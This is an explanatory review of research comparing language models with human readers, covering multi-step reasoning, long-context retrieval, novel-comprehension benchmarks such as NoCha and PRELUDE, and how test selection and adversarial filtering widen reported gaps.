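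Marking errors can inflate the ratio too. In mathematics, *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found that each model could solve the intermediate steps but not the whole problem in 33% to 48% of the problem families. GPT-5.5 then checked these cases for faulty reference answers and for correct replies that the grading program had rejected. Removing the cases with such errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%. Some of the remaining failures are hard to attribute to marking errors. On one family, the small model Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem in all eight attempts even when it was given both answers.

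### Why writing out the steps helps

Experiments with small models trained on invented facts suggest a reason for these failures. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network on many single facts of the form "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", along with some two-step combinations. The network could then combine new pairs of facts if the second fact had already been the second step of some combination in training. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the network had learned that fact.

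The network seems to fail because the second fact isn't available in the layers that need it. In a two-step question, the lower layers find B, and the upper layers then have to get from B to C. But when the network learned "B leads to C" as a single fact, the lower layers got from B to C and the upper layers only turned the result into an answer. When Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that the text passed through the same layers twice, the network could combine facts in the cases that had failed.

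Written steps probably help for a similar reason. Once B is in the text, the model reads it as input and can begin the second step in its lowest layer. Larger models have the same trouble without written steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on invented facts, failed to combine two of them but could combine one with a real fact.

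More recent models can do some of this without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions they had to answer immediately, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of the three-step questions right, but every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

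Greenblatt's scores measure only accuracy, so a wrong answer caused by a missing fact also counts as a failure. The Gemini result is also less certain than the others because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt forced it to start its answer immediately and marked any reply with visible reasoning as wrong. This workaround could have lowered Gemini's score or missed some hidden reasoning. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 did not need it, and their scores still differ by more than 20 points.

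Small models are still poor at reasoning with facts they have. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on seven short sentences: three giving people's birth years, three saying that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question about a birth year. When the models had to give the year directly, none reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Missing knowledge cannot explain this, because the text contained every fact they needed.

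For reading tests, this matters most for the older models. A fine-tuned BERT scores each answer option in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps, but the train-ticket dialogue takes several inferences. This may partly explain why the gap on C3 was somewhat wider for questions that require information from several sentences. People taking an exam can stop and think, so a fair comparison should also let the model work through intermediate steps before answering.

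### Forty clinical questions

The boldest claim for weak reasoning comes from Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*. They gave six models short clinical texts, each with a statement, and asked whether the text entails the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. There were four kinds of task, with ten items each:

- Causal attribution: 8 of 20 wounds healed within two weeks of treatment with a cream, and the statement is that the cream speeds up healing. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell.
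- Compositional grounding: the text combines a patient, a drug and a dose, and the reader has to judge them together. In one item, a woman with severe kidney disease takes a dose of metformin that is dangerous for her, and the statement is that she can expect several benefits.
- Epistemic verification: a patient has a fever, flank pain and bacteria in her urine, but her doctor suggests a pulled muscle. The reader has to go by the evidence.
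- Risk abstraction: in a list of side effects, 20 of 70 patients had pain at the injection site and 3 had heart attacks. The statement is that the pain was the highest risk.

Each item had a matching knowledge probe with one true and one false statement. For the woman with kidney disease, the true statement is that her dose is unsafe because it greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The models answered every item and probe ten times, both directly and with written steps. The table gives the scores of two reasoning models with written steps, and the average over all six models and both kinds of prompt.

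| Accuracy (%) | o3: task | o3: probe | Gemini 2.5 Pro: task | Gemini 2.5 Pro: probe | All: task | All: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 72 | 100 | 73 | 99 | 46 | 93 |
| Compositional grounding | 0 | 97 | 1 | 100 | 5 | 96 |
| Epistemic verification | 17 | 98 | 29 | 100 | 24 | 93 |
| Risk abstraction | 0 | 86 | 11 | 94 | 9 | 86 |

Jullien and colleagues report that models averaged 92% on the probes and 25% on the tasks, although the task scores they give for individual models average about 21%. They conclude that models have the clinical knowledge but lack the internal structure to use it, and that larger models alone will not fix this.

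The scores are too low to support the explanation that models have the knowledge but fail to reason with it. Guessing among three answers would score about 33%, but o3 scored 0% on two of the tasks. A model that reasons badly should still be right occasionally, so one that is always wrong is probably interpreting the question differently. The prompts could explain why, since the model is instructed to use established medical knowledge in the probe but is asked only how the statement relates to the text in the task.

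Some of the official answers are also debatable. For the woman on metformin, the official answer is "contradiction", but a drug can be dangerous for a patient and still lower her blood sugar, so a careful reader might say that the text leaves the matter open. The paper is also inconsistent about causal claims. Its template labels them as contradictions, but its discussion of the wound example praises a model for answering "neutral". If the scoring followed the template, that answer counted as an error.

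The probes are also easier because they spell out the argument. The model only has to recognise it as sound, rather than recall the relevant fact unprompted and see that it applies.

The individual replies are better evidence than the averages. One model was given the wound example twice. It answered once that healing could not be credited to the cream without a control group, and once that the cream works because 40% healed. It evidently knew the rule but did not always apply it. Similarly, most leading models of early 2025 gave the wrong answer to the Winograd question about stirring coffee with a pen, although they presumably knew what ink does in a hot drink.

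None of this shows a fundamental limit. Jullien and colleagues call their conclusions indicative rather than definitive because they had only 40 items. They also tested no doctors, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier. Greenblatt's two-step questions are a different task, but the rise from 9.7% to 60% shows that at least one failure to combine known facts has become much less common as models have improved. A rerun on current models would have little value unless it also used the same instructions for the tasks and the probes.

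### Finding the sentence that matters

To apply knowledge to a text, a reader first has to notice which sentence it applies to. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by hiding one relevant sentence in a long text of unrelated book snippets. In one example, the sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The sentence and the question share no important words, so only a reader who knows that the opera house is in Dresden can connect them.

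Some questions need a second step, such as which character has been to the state of Saxony. Others need common sense instead of geography. For example, if Yuki has been vegan for years, Yuki is the character who cannot eat fish. The test has 58 pairs of questions and sentences, and the researchers placed each sentence at 26 positions in each of five texts, which makes 7,540 trials for each text length.

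The table shows how accuracy fell as the text got longer. The base score combines each question's best result on texts of up to 1,000 tokens.

| Accuracy (%) | Base score | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.0 | 89.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 87.4 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 82.7 | 63.9 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 84.0 | 61.7 | 29.8 |
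| GPT-4o mini | 84.9 | 58.2 | 32.6 | 13.7 |

The base scores make this a cleaner test than the clinical one. In a short text, GPT-4o could recall where the opera house was and drew the right conclusion almost every time. It failed on three in ten trials when the text was long, even though the question, the sentence and the knowledge required were the same.

Modarressi and colleagues attribute the failures to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each earlier word when it processes a new one. A word that appears in both the question and the text provides a strong signal, but an association like the one between Dresden and its opera house is weaker and harder to detect among thousands of other words. Their control experiments fit this explanation. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.5% when the question named the opera house itself, but when the question did not, it scored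 56.2% on one-step questions and 25.9% on two-step ones.

Answer options helped almost as much. With four character names to choose from, Llama's score on the two-step questions rose from 25.9% to 87.2%. Guessing explains some of the gain, but the names also give the model words to match in the text. A multiple-choice test can therefore hide this weakness. Adding an irrelevant sentence that contained the word from the question lowered accuracy. GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its base score on texts of up to 8,000 tokens without the misleading sentence, but only up to 1,000 with it. The models tested on C3 also tended to choose options that resembled the passage.

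Writing out the reasoning steps helped only partly. It raised Llama's accuracy on two-step questions from 42.7% to 56.7% at 16,000 tokens, and from 25.9% to 34.3% at 32,000. On the ten hardest pairs, the reasoning model o1 had a base score of 99.9% but fell to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. The question gives only one clue, so the model has little to break down into steps.

These models are from early 2025 or earlier. Modarressi and colleagues did not test people, who might also overlook one sentence in a text as long as a short novel. In any case, the effect cannot explain much of the gap on C3, because the passages there average little more than a hundred characters and even the weaker models in the table did far better on short texts.

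### When the passage contradicts what the model knows

Knowledge can also interfere with reading. If a story is set in a world where water boils at 50 degrees, a model that says it boils at 100 degrees there has ignored the passage. In MRCEval, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini both did worse on such questions than a small Llama model, so neither more knowledge nor more reasoning reliably solved the problem.

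The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) connects this kind of mistake with the psychological concept of inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a habitual response when the situation calls for another. It reports that models often stick to learned patterns even after the context has changed. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that models may fall back on what they remember even when the prompt contains all the information they need.

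A model could avoid this by always accepting the text, but that would be wrong too. In the clinical example with the pulled muscle, one reply described infection as a reasonable diagnosis given the evidence, then rejected it because the doctor had said otherwise. The model should have used its medical knowledge to overrule the doctor's claim. A good reader must decide whether a surprising statement is a premise to accept or a mistake to notice, and test instructions do not always make that clear.

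Conflicts of this kind are probably rare on tests like C3 and RACE, which use ordinary stories, dialogues and articles. A model's knowledge of the world will usually agree with these passages and often reveals the answer.

### Can anyone separate the two?

The hypotheses of missing knowledge and weak reasoning assume that an error has one cause or the other. FinEval-KR tried to tell them apart by supplying the knowledge. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, did the reverse and varied the opportunity to reason. They had 15 models answer each question once immediately and once after written steps. They took the accuracy of the quick answers as a measure of knowledge and the change as a measure of reasoning:

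reasoning gain = slow accuracy − quick accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

On MMLU, for example, the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft's Phi family rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. The model changed 10.2% of its answers from wrong to right and 4.2% from right to wrong. The smallest Qwen model corrected more of its answers, 13.8%, but changed 17.7% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell by 3.9 points.

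The average gain was 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It was 0.0 in psychology and sociology, and the models lost 3.0 points in political science. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors in these three subjects come from missing facts, which reasoning can't supply. Similarly, in MRCEval, training on written-out reasoning was associated with a large gain in arithmetic and a loss in common sense.

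The weak point of this subtraction is its assumption that a quick answer is pure recall. Greenblatt's models combined two or three facts without writing out any steps, and Yang and colleagues would have counted those answers as knowledge. Writing can also help a model remember facts, as it did slightly with those from Arabic Wikipedia. The subtraction therefore measures how much a model gains from writing, which is useful to know but is not the same as reasoning.

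Wang and colleagues instead examined the internal states of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's state just before the answer and trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from it. On two tests of scientific and biomedical facts, the classifier became more accurate towards the later layers. On a logic test and a mathematics test, it stayed close to the baseline in two of the three models. The models thus seem to have the answer to a factual question before they start writing, but often still have to work out the answer to a reasoning question.

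Wang and colleagues also found that the share of near-zero values in the lower layers varied considerably between tests, but most of this pattern disappeared when they added the same ending to every question. Such a pattern could easily be mistaken for a sign of recall or reasoning. They claim to show associations, not causes, and they treat recall and reasoning as two ends of a continuum because most questions need some of each.

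Writing out reasoning steps raised the average score on reasoning tests for 14 of 16 models and on knowledge tests for 9. Larger models improved more consistently on knowledge than on reasoning, as Yang and colleagues had also found. Wang and colleagues then replaced the correct option on a science test with "none of the above". Accuracy dropped sharply, and writing out steps recovered only part of the loss. The models had apparently been recognising the right answer more than deriving it, so even a good score on a factual question may overstate what a model can recall unaided.

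A more basic objection is that one model can infer the answer to a question that another model recalls. Khandelwal and Pavlick traced which words a small Llama model was closest to producing at each layer. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared first, then the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared with no sign of the director, so the model seems to have linked the film and the year directly. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) cites a similar finding, in which the final answer became readable inside a model before the middle step did.

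Whether a question requires reasoning depends on how familiar its wording is, and familiarity is a matter of degree. Greenblatt left out questions about "the 17th US president" because texts use that phrase for Andrew Johnson so often that it works almost like his name. The question about mother and son in the train-ticket dialogue may be similar. A reader may infer the relationship from "you and my dad", or may have heard such phrases often enough to recognize it without inference. If a model gets that question wrong, researchers may be unable to tell whether it lacked a fact or failed to draw a conclusion. They can still test whether a hint or time to write before answering corrects the mistake.

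## Do models still trail people on whole books and literary texts?

By 2025, models scored about as well as people on short exam passages but far worse on whole novels. On a 2024 test about recent fiction, GPT-4o judged 56% of paired claims correctly, while readers of the same books would have judged about 95% correctly. On short literary passages, the best model of 2024 scored slightly above the average of three PhD students and slightly below the best of them. Newer models have been tested on novels and literary analysis, but no human scores were reported for those tests.

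### True and false claims about new novels

In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues tested 11 models on NoCha, a set of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. The books average 98,500 words, and all but four came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models probably did not know them from training. People who had already read the books wrote true claims about events in them, then made a false version of each by changing as little as possible. One pair is about a supposed key in the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character named Nusis cannot work out what type of portal it opens, and the false claim is that she can. The "key" is really a cure for a poison, so there is no portal to identify.

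The model receives the whole book and one claim, writes an explanation and answers true or false. It gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. GPT-4o scored highest, at 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 48.1%. Every open model scored below 25%.

For the human baseline, Karpinska and colleagues hired one new reader for each of six books. These readers agreed with the answer key on 148 of 152 individual claims, or 97.4%. If the claims made up 76 pairs, the four errors fell in two to four of them, so the readers judged 95% to 97% of pairs correctly. GPT-4o averaged 76.7% per claim. The gap is about 21 points per claim and about 40 points per pair.

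When GPT-4o failed on a pair, it usually could not tell which version of events in the book was true. The published counts imply that it gave the same answer to both claims in 258 of the 617 pairs it judged, although the two contradict each other. It got both wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, in only 15 pairs.

### Length, setting and unstated meaning

Karpinska and colleagues had annotators judge how much of the book a reader needs to settle each of 121 of the pairs. The commercial models averaged 59.8% on pairs that need only one or two sentences, 47.6% on those that need a longer passage and 41.6% on those that need the whole book. Only about 15 pairs are in the first group, so the 18-point gap between the first and last groups is a rough estimate.

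Irrelevant text causes some of the models' errors. Four of the books are story collections, so the researchers could test models on a story with and without the rest of the collection. A story averaged about 21,000 tokens and a collection about 129,000. Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 points lower when given the whole collection, while the Gemini models' scores dropped little. Similarly, in *NOLIMA*, models missed a relevant sentence in a long text. But no model did very well on the single stories, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

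Prior knowledge seems to matter too. The commercial models scored 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, which includes fantasy. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can use knowledge of the real world when a story is set there, but need more information from the text when the author invents a world. The speculative books were also the longest on average, but length does not explain why the models did better on the historical books than on the shorter contemporary ones. Memorization might explain this, because any of the four classics without fantastic elements would count as historical.

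Some of the errors involve the kind of inference that C3 requires over a few lines of text. In one novel, the ghost of Sonya's grandmother plays music to cheer her up and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected the claim that this ghost is benevolent because the text never quite states it. Readers accepted the claim, since they judge kindness by what someone does. The instruction to answer "false" if any part of a claim was false may have contributed to this error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have been too strict in general, as it recognised 83.5% of the false claims but only 55.3% of the true ones.

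Models also sometimes gave faulty explanations for correct answers. Three of the researchers checked explanations for seven books they had read themselves. GPT-4o's explanations were faulty for 15 of its 69 correct answers, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's for 27 of its 41. In one case, GPT-4o correctly placed the clues to a murder by poison early in the book, but cited a "bloodied handprint" from a passage about what mystery novels usually contain.

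### Remembering famous novels

NoCha needs new books because a model may be able to answer questions about a famous one without reading it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) measures how much of a book's text a model can reproduce. In its best run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby* and 95.5% of *1984*, but only 2.0% of *Beloved* and 0.1% of *Catch-22*. A model may still know about a book when it can reproduce little of the text, just as most people who know the plot of *Catch-22* could not recite it.

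Scores on tests that use well-known books are therefore hard to interpret, because models may remember the books. Karpinska and colleagues point out that the novels in one such test, NovelQA, are publicly available and probably in the training data. They also object that many of its harder questions only require collecting facts, such as how many times a character named Bran jumped off and ran.

The same problem affects the public part of NoCha, which covers only classic novels. Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) write in *PRELUDE* that language models have largely conquered it, but by their own figures GPT-4o scored 80.2% without seeing the books, 17 points below the human score of 97.0%. This is accuracy per claim, where guessing earns 50%, and it is close to the 76.7% that GPT-4o had scored on the larger NoCha test with the books in its prompt. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o relevant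 excerpts, its score fell to 73.8%. These results are good evidence that GPT-4o remembers the classics, but not that models have learned to read novels.

### Invented pasts for known characters

Yu and colleagues tried to keep models from answering from memory by asking about events that are not in any book. They had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o invent earlier lives for 40 characters from 13 novels, and split these into 795 short episodes. Annotators who had read the novels several times then decided whether each episode fits the story. In one simple case, Eustace Scrubb from the Narnia books is born in London, but the novel says he was born in Cambridge. Most cases are less direct, and 88% require evidence from more than one part of the book.

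For the human baseline, three other readers judged 100 episodes from books they knew well. Yu and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "consistent" and "contradict". The readers scored 81.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on the full set of episodes, scored 65.1.

Gemini scored 65.1 without any text from the books, so the score reflects what it remembered and could infer. With 40 excerpts from the novel, about 20,000 tokens, its score fell to 60.7. Yu and colleagues did not give any model a whole book. The human score comes from people who knew the entire story, so the 16.6-point gap is not between people and models that had read the same text.

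The next table covers only the 100 episodes that people judged. The last column gives the share of episodes with a right answer and sound reasoning behind it.

| Reader | Text available | Macro F1 | Accuracy (%) | Right with sound reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Novels they knew | 81.7 | 82 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 65.0 | 65.0 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 64.3 | 68.7 | 43 |
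| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 excerpts | 59.1 | 66.0 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 excerpts | 55.8 | 63.3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 excerpts | 60.7 | 66.3 | 47 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | Web search | 62.5 | 63 | 51 |

The gap in sound reasoning is 32 to 36 points for the ordinary models and 28 points for DeepResearch, a service that searches the web and writes reports. These gaps are about twice the gaps in accuracy, as expected when a reader can guess between only two labels.

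With excerpts, several models were too quick to call episodes contradictory, often because of small or debatable inconsistencies. On the 100 shared episodes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 for "consistent" fell from 52.0 to 37.5 when it received excerpts. A model that sees only a small part of a book has less information for judging whether a detail is important than a person who knows the whole book. Excerpts did help some models, including GPT-4o, whose macro F1 on the full set rose from 57.8 to 62.9.

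### Napoleon and the abbé

Yu and colleagues maintain that PRELUDE requires little background knowledge, and that even a middle-school pupil who fully understood the story could often judge correctly. One of their examples suggests that this is too optimistic. It is an invented episode about Faria, a prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*. To see that it contradicts the novel, the reader has to work out that Faria was arrested while Napoleon was emperor, and to know that the Bourbon Restoration removed Napoleon from power. Dumas's first readers knew this history well. A careful reader could pick up some of it from the novel, which deals with Napoleon's exile and return, but a pupil who had never heard of the Bourbons would find it hard.

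In another episode, Faria learns about poisons in India by studying an ancient medical text, the *Charaka Samhita*. The official explanation is that he never shows medical expertise in the novel and does not speak Hindi. Readers can check the first reason using only the novel, but the second requires outside knowledge and is mistaken, because the *Charaka Samhita* is in Sanskrit.

Models can certainly state when Napoleon fell, so a lack of such knowledge is unlikely to explain why they trail people on PRELUDE. A model that misses the contradiction has more likely failed to connect this date with Faria's arrest, or failed to find the arrest in its excerpts. The example still shows that a long novel can require prior knowledge, as a short exam passage can, and that test makers may not notice when they rely on it.

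### What a model can do with the whole novel

A model can answer many more questions about a novel correctly when it is given the whole book. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% with the entire novel in its prompt, 60.6% when it could instead search the novel up to eight times, and 50.1% with only three short excerpts. Its accuracy stayed about the same on longer books, while that of the other three models that could take in the longest books declined.

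This suggests that PRELUDE's excerpts may have lowered Gemini's score. On NoCha, having the whole book helped less. On the pairs that all the commercial models judged, GPT-4o scored 58.2% with the book and 51.0% with 50 excerpts.

Memory can explain little of Gemini's score on SagaScale. Du and colleagues began with 11,584 generated questions and had four strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer them without the books. They removed every question that any of the four got right, which was most of the set. On the remaining questions, no model scored above 11.7% without the text.

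SagaScale compares models only with one another, so the 20.4% of questions that Gemini missed doesn't measure the gap between models and people. Five questions in a sample of 100 were not fully correct, and people might miss some questions too, because they forget details of novels. The questions may also be easier than NoCha's in one respect, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote them from encyclopaedia articles as well as excerpts, and such articles mostly cover a novel's main events.

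*Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) gave a less favourable result. It asks models to report a novel's plot, the make-up of its world and how much time passes in the story. None of the seven models tested kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of an average book in NoCha. To track elapsed time, a reader must add up small clues from across the book, and a model that can find any single event may still be bad at this. This test also lacks a human baseline.

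Models have beaten people on at least one test of long texts. According to *LongBench v2*, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, 4 points above the human baseline. The texts include novels and many other kinds of writing, and run to as many as 2 million words. The people had 15 minutes per question, too little time to read most of the texts, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model compares with someone who has read and remembered a whole novel.

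Fiction.liveBench takes its stories from a website where amateur authors share their work. It has 36 questions about 30 stories, according to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the benchmark's results. The questions test whether models can follow the characters' thoughts and the order of events, and draw conclusions from hints. Each story comes in several lengths that preserve the important details, which is a good way to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. But with only 36 questions, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 92%, and without a human baseline it would not show that a model reads stories better than people.

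### Close reading of short passages

Literary texts can be hard even when they are short. In *KRISTEVA*, Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested close reading, the detailed analysis of how a passage creates its meaning. They took 49 student essays from an introductory university course on classical literature, kept those with good grades, and used GPT-4o to extract the students' points. OpenAI's o1-preview then wrote most of the wrong answer options. The 1,331 multiple-choice questions each cover stylistic features, the context of the work, or the connection between the two.

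In one passage, from a play about Medea, she tells King Creon that she cannot hurt kings and asks how he ever hurt her. The first questions are about the rhetorical device in her last remark, its purpose and its effect. Context can completely change the meaning of such a passage. A reader who knows that Medea will soon cause Creon's death hears her reassurance as a threat.

The 19 models scored between 49.7% and 69.7%. The best was Phi-4, a fairly small model from Microsoft. For comparison, three PhD students in the humanities answered a subset of the questions. The table shows the best model's score on each task, the students' weighted average and the best student's score.

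| Accuracy (%) | Best model | Average student | Best student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the stylistic feature | 49.3 | 57.1 | 66.7 |
| Find it in the passage | 98.6 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Identify its elements | 83.3 | 67.3 | 91.7 |
| Explain its purpose | 67.5 | 60.7 | 71.4 |
| Rank features by importance | 62.3 | 28.8 | 75.0 |
| Explain the effect on the reader | 75.6 | 58.5 | 71.4 |
| Choose the relevant context | 67.6 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
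| Rank contexts by importance | 35.7 | 25.1 | 66.7 |
| Explain why a context matters | 78.9 | 78.9 | 100.0 |
| Match features with contexts | 47.0 | 52.8 | 71.4 |
| Explain how they are connected | 91.0 | 78.2 | 100.0 |
| All questions | 69.7 | 65.6 | 74.7 |

Sui and colleagues conclude that people are ahead on 10 of the 11 tasks, but this is true only of the best of three students on each task, who is not always the same person. The average student beat the best model on three tasks, tied on one and lost on seven. Using the best of three scores can also inflate the human result through luck, especially for question types where each student answered few questions. On ranking features by importance, for example, one student scored 75% and the other two scored zero.

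Choosing the relevant context depends most directly on prior knowledge, because the reader must know which historical, cultural or biographical facts bear on the passage. On this task, the average student was 1.7 points ahead of the best model and the best student was 7.4 points ahead, but either difference could be due to chance. The 2024 models evidently had quite a lot of background information on these works. They did worse at matching features with contexts, where the best model scored 47.0%, but the average student scored only 52.8%.

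Part of the difficulty may come from the answer key. The official answers come from essays by mostly first-year students, and the instructor checked them for plausibility. An experienced reader can reasonably disagree about which of two features matters more. Sui and colleagues also acknowledge that model-written distractors may make the test easier for models, and two of the PhD students found the multiple-choice format hard to get used to. Both problems would make the human scores too low relative to the models'.

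The newest evidence comes from *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), for which experts wrote 236 open questions on language, logic and literature, each with an ideal answer. Experts also marked the replies of 17 models. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.3% of the possible marks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%. On literary analysis, the 17 models averaged 35.1%, but this includes small and older models as well as two base models that scored almost nothing.

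Several questions contain a false assumption. One quotes Othello's "Excellent wretch!" speech about Desdemona and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions. The ideal answer is that Othello has no suspicions yet, and that "wretch" was a term of great tenderness in Elizabethan English. A reader needs to know the plot and the old meaning of the word, the kind of linguistic knowledge that models lacked in classical Chinese. Another question presents Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot. All 17 models scored zero because they didn't adequately explain how the new style changes the meaning and turns the speech into parody.

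GPT-5.6 Sol marked a separate set of replies and gave those on literary analysis 83.7% for relevance but only 27.6% for covering the points in the ideal answer. The replies were usually on topic but left out points the expert considered essential, which another expert might also have left out. No people took the LALA test. Its "human" scores are the marks experts gave the models, so the 27.7 points between Claude Fable 5 and full marks are not a gap between models and people.

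## Why do new tests keep showing a gap?

On SWAG, a 2018 test of choosing how a short description continues, people scored 88% and the first models scored below 60%. Within a few months, BERT reached 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) then introduced a harder test in the same format, on which people scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%.

The gap between models and human readers did not last on SWAG or ReCoRD, and it has closed or nearly closed on C3 and RACE. Even if no single gap lasts, some test can still show one every year, provided that researchers release new tests as fast as models catch up on the old ones.

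### Choosing tests by their gap

Researchers often look for a gap when they decide which tests to publish. In 2019, the makers of SuperGLUE asked other researchers for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They accepted six and added the two hardest tasks from GLUE. Bowman and Dahl write that the large majority of the submitted tasks had to be left out because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowd workers.

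The original SuperGLUE paper gives a wider range of reasons for the choice of tasks than Bowman, who helped to make the collection. Wang and colleagues rejected some proposals because of licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. They then tested BERT and crowd workers on the remaining tasks, and dropped those that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT. By either account, a task on which BERT matched people was unlikely to be included. This was sensible for a collection meant to measure progress, but it can't be used to estimate how often models trail people.

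Yu and colleagues go further and list a significant gap among the criteria for a good test of long texts. They turn it into a score:

gap score = (human score − best model's score) / (human score − chance level)

For PRELUDE this is (82 − 61) / (82 − 50), or 66%, the highest of the five tests that Yu and colleagues compare. The figure for NarrativeQA is 49%, although its gap is larger in points (28 against 21). Yu and colleagues argue that a gap points to abilities that a general system should have, and that low human scores usually signal poor annotation. The second argument is a reason to want high human scores, but it gives no reason to want low model scores.

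Researchers also stop using tests when models catch up with people. There is no fixed rule, but they usually look for a harder test by the time the best models score 90% to 95%, and sometimes earlier. SuperGLUE replaced GLUE when the best model had only just passed the human score, with 88.4.

Keeping an old test useful once models score near the top would take far more questions. Bowman and Dahl point out that going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%. A few thousand questions are enough to detect the one-point gain, but detecting the 0.1-point gain takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, so a new, harder test is usually cheaper.

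### Ten draft tests a year

A made-up example shows how this selection affects published results. Suppose researchers draft ten tests every year and publish only those with a gap above 15 points. In the first year, the gaps are 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 26, 32 and 42 points, which average 20. Models then improve, and every gap shrinks by 4 points a year, both on the old tests and in each new set of drafts.

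| Year | Average gap, all ten drafts | Drafts published | Average gap, newly published tests | Average gap, tests published in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 26.0 | 26 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 26.5 | 22 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 25.3 | 18 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 25.0 | 14 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 21.0 | 10 |

Over the first four years, the average gap in the drafts falls by 12 points, while the average gap on newly published tests falls by only 1. Someone who read only the new papers would think that models had barely narrowed the gap. The number of published tests also falls, from six to two, but a reader would need to know how many drafts there had been to see the trend from this. The last column is a better measure of the trend because it tracks the same tests over time.

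The published average is this steady because a few drafts have much larger gaps than the rest. If the gaps were evenly spaced, the published average would fall about half as fast as the average of all the drafts.

### Keeping the questions that a model misses

Researchers can also select individual questions through adversarial filtering, in which they run a model on a large set of questions and keep those it gets wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) used this method to build *ReCoRD*, a test of common sense in news articles. A program took the opening of each article as the passage and made 770,000 questions by removing a name from later sentences. The researchers then trained SAN, a leading reading model of the time, on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on every question.

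The researchers discarded the 68% of questions that SAN answered correctly. Crowd workers tried the rest and got about half right. A question was kept only if a worker had answered it correctly, and each question in the final test set needed correct answers from two workers.

| Questions | Number | SAN (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generated questions | 770,000 | 68 | at most 84 |
| Questions that SAN missed | 244,000 | 0 | about 50 |
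| Final test set | 10,000 | 39.8 | 91.3 |

The researchers did not give people the questions that SAN had answered correctly. If people had got all of those right, along with the half of the remaining questions they did get right, they would have scored 84% overall. The gap on the unfiltered questions was therefore at most 16 points, compared with 51.5 points on the final test, for which SAN was retrained on filtered questions.

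The procedure selected questions that the model got wrong and people got right, so it was bound to widen the gap. The human score came from another worker, who answered questions that two workers had already got right. Many of the questions that people missed were probably ambiguous, though, and removing them made the test better.

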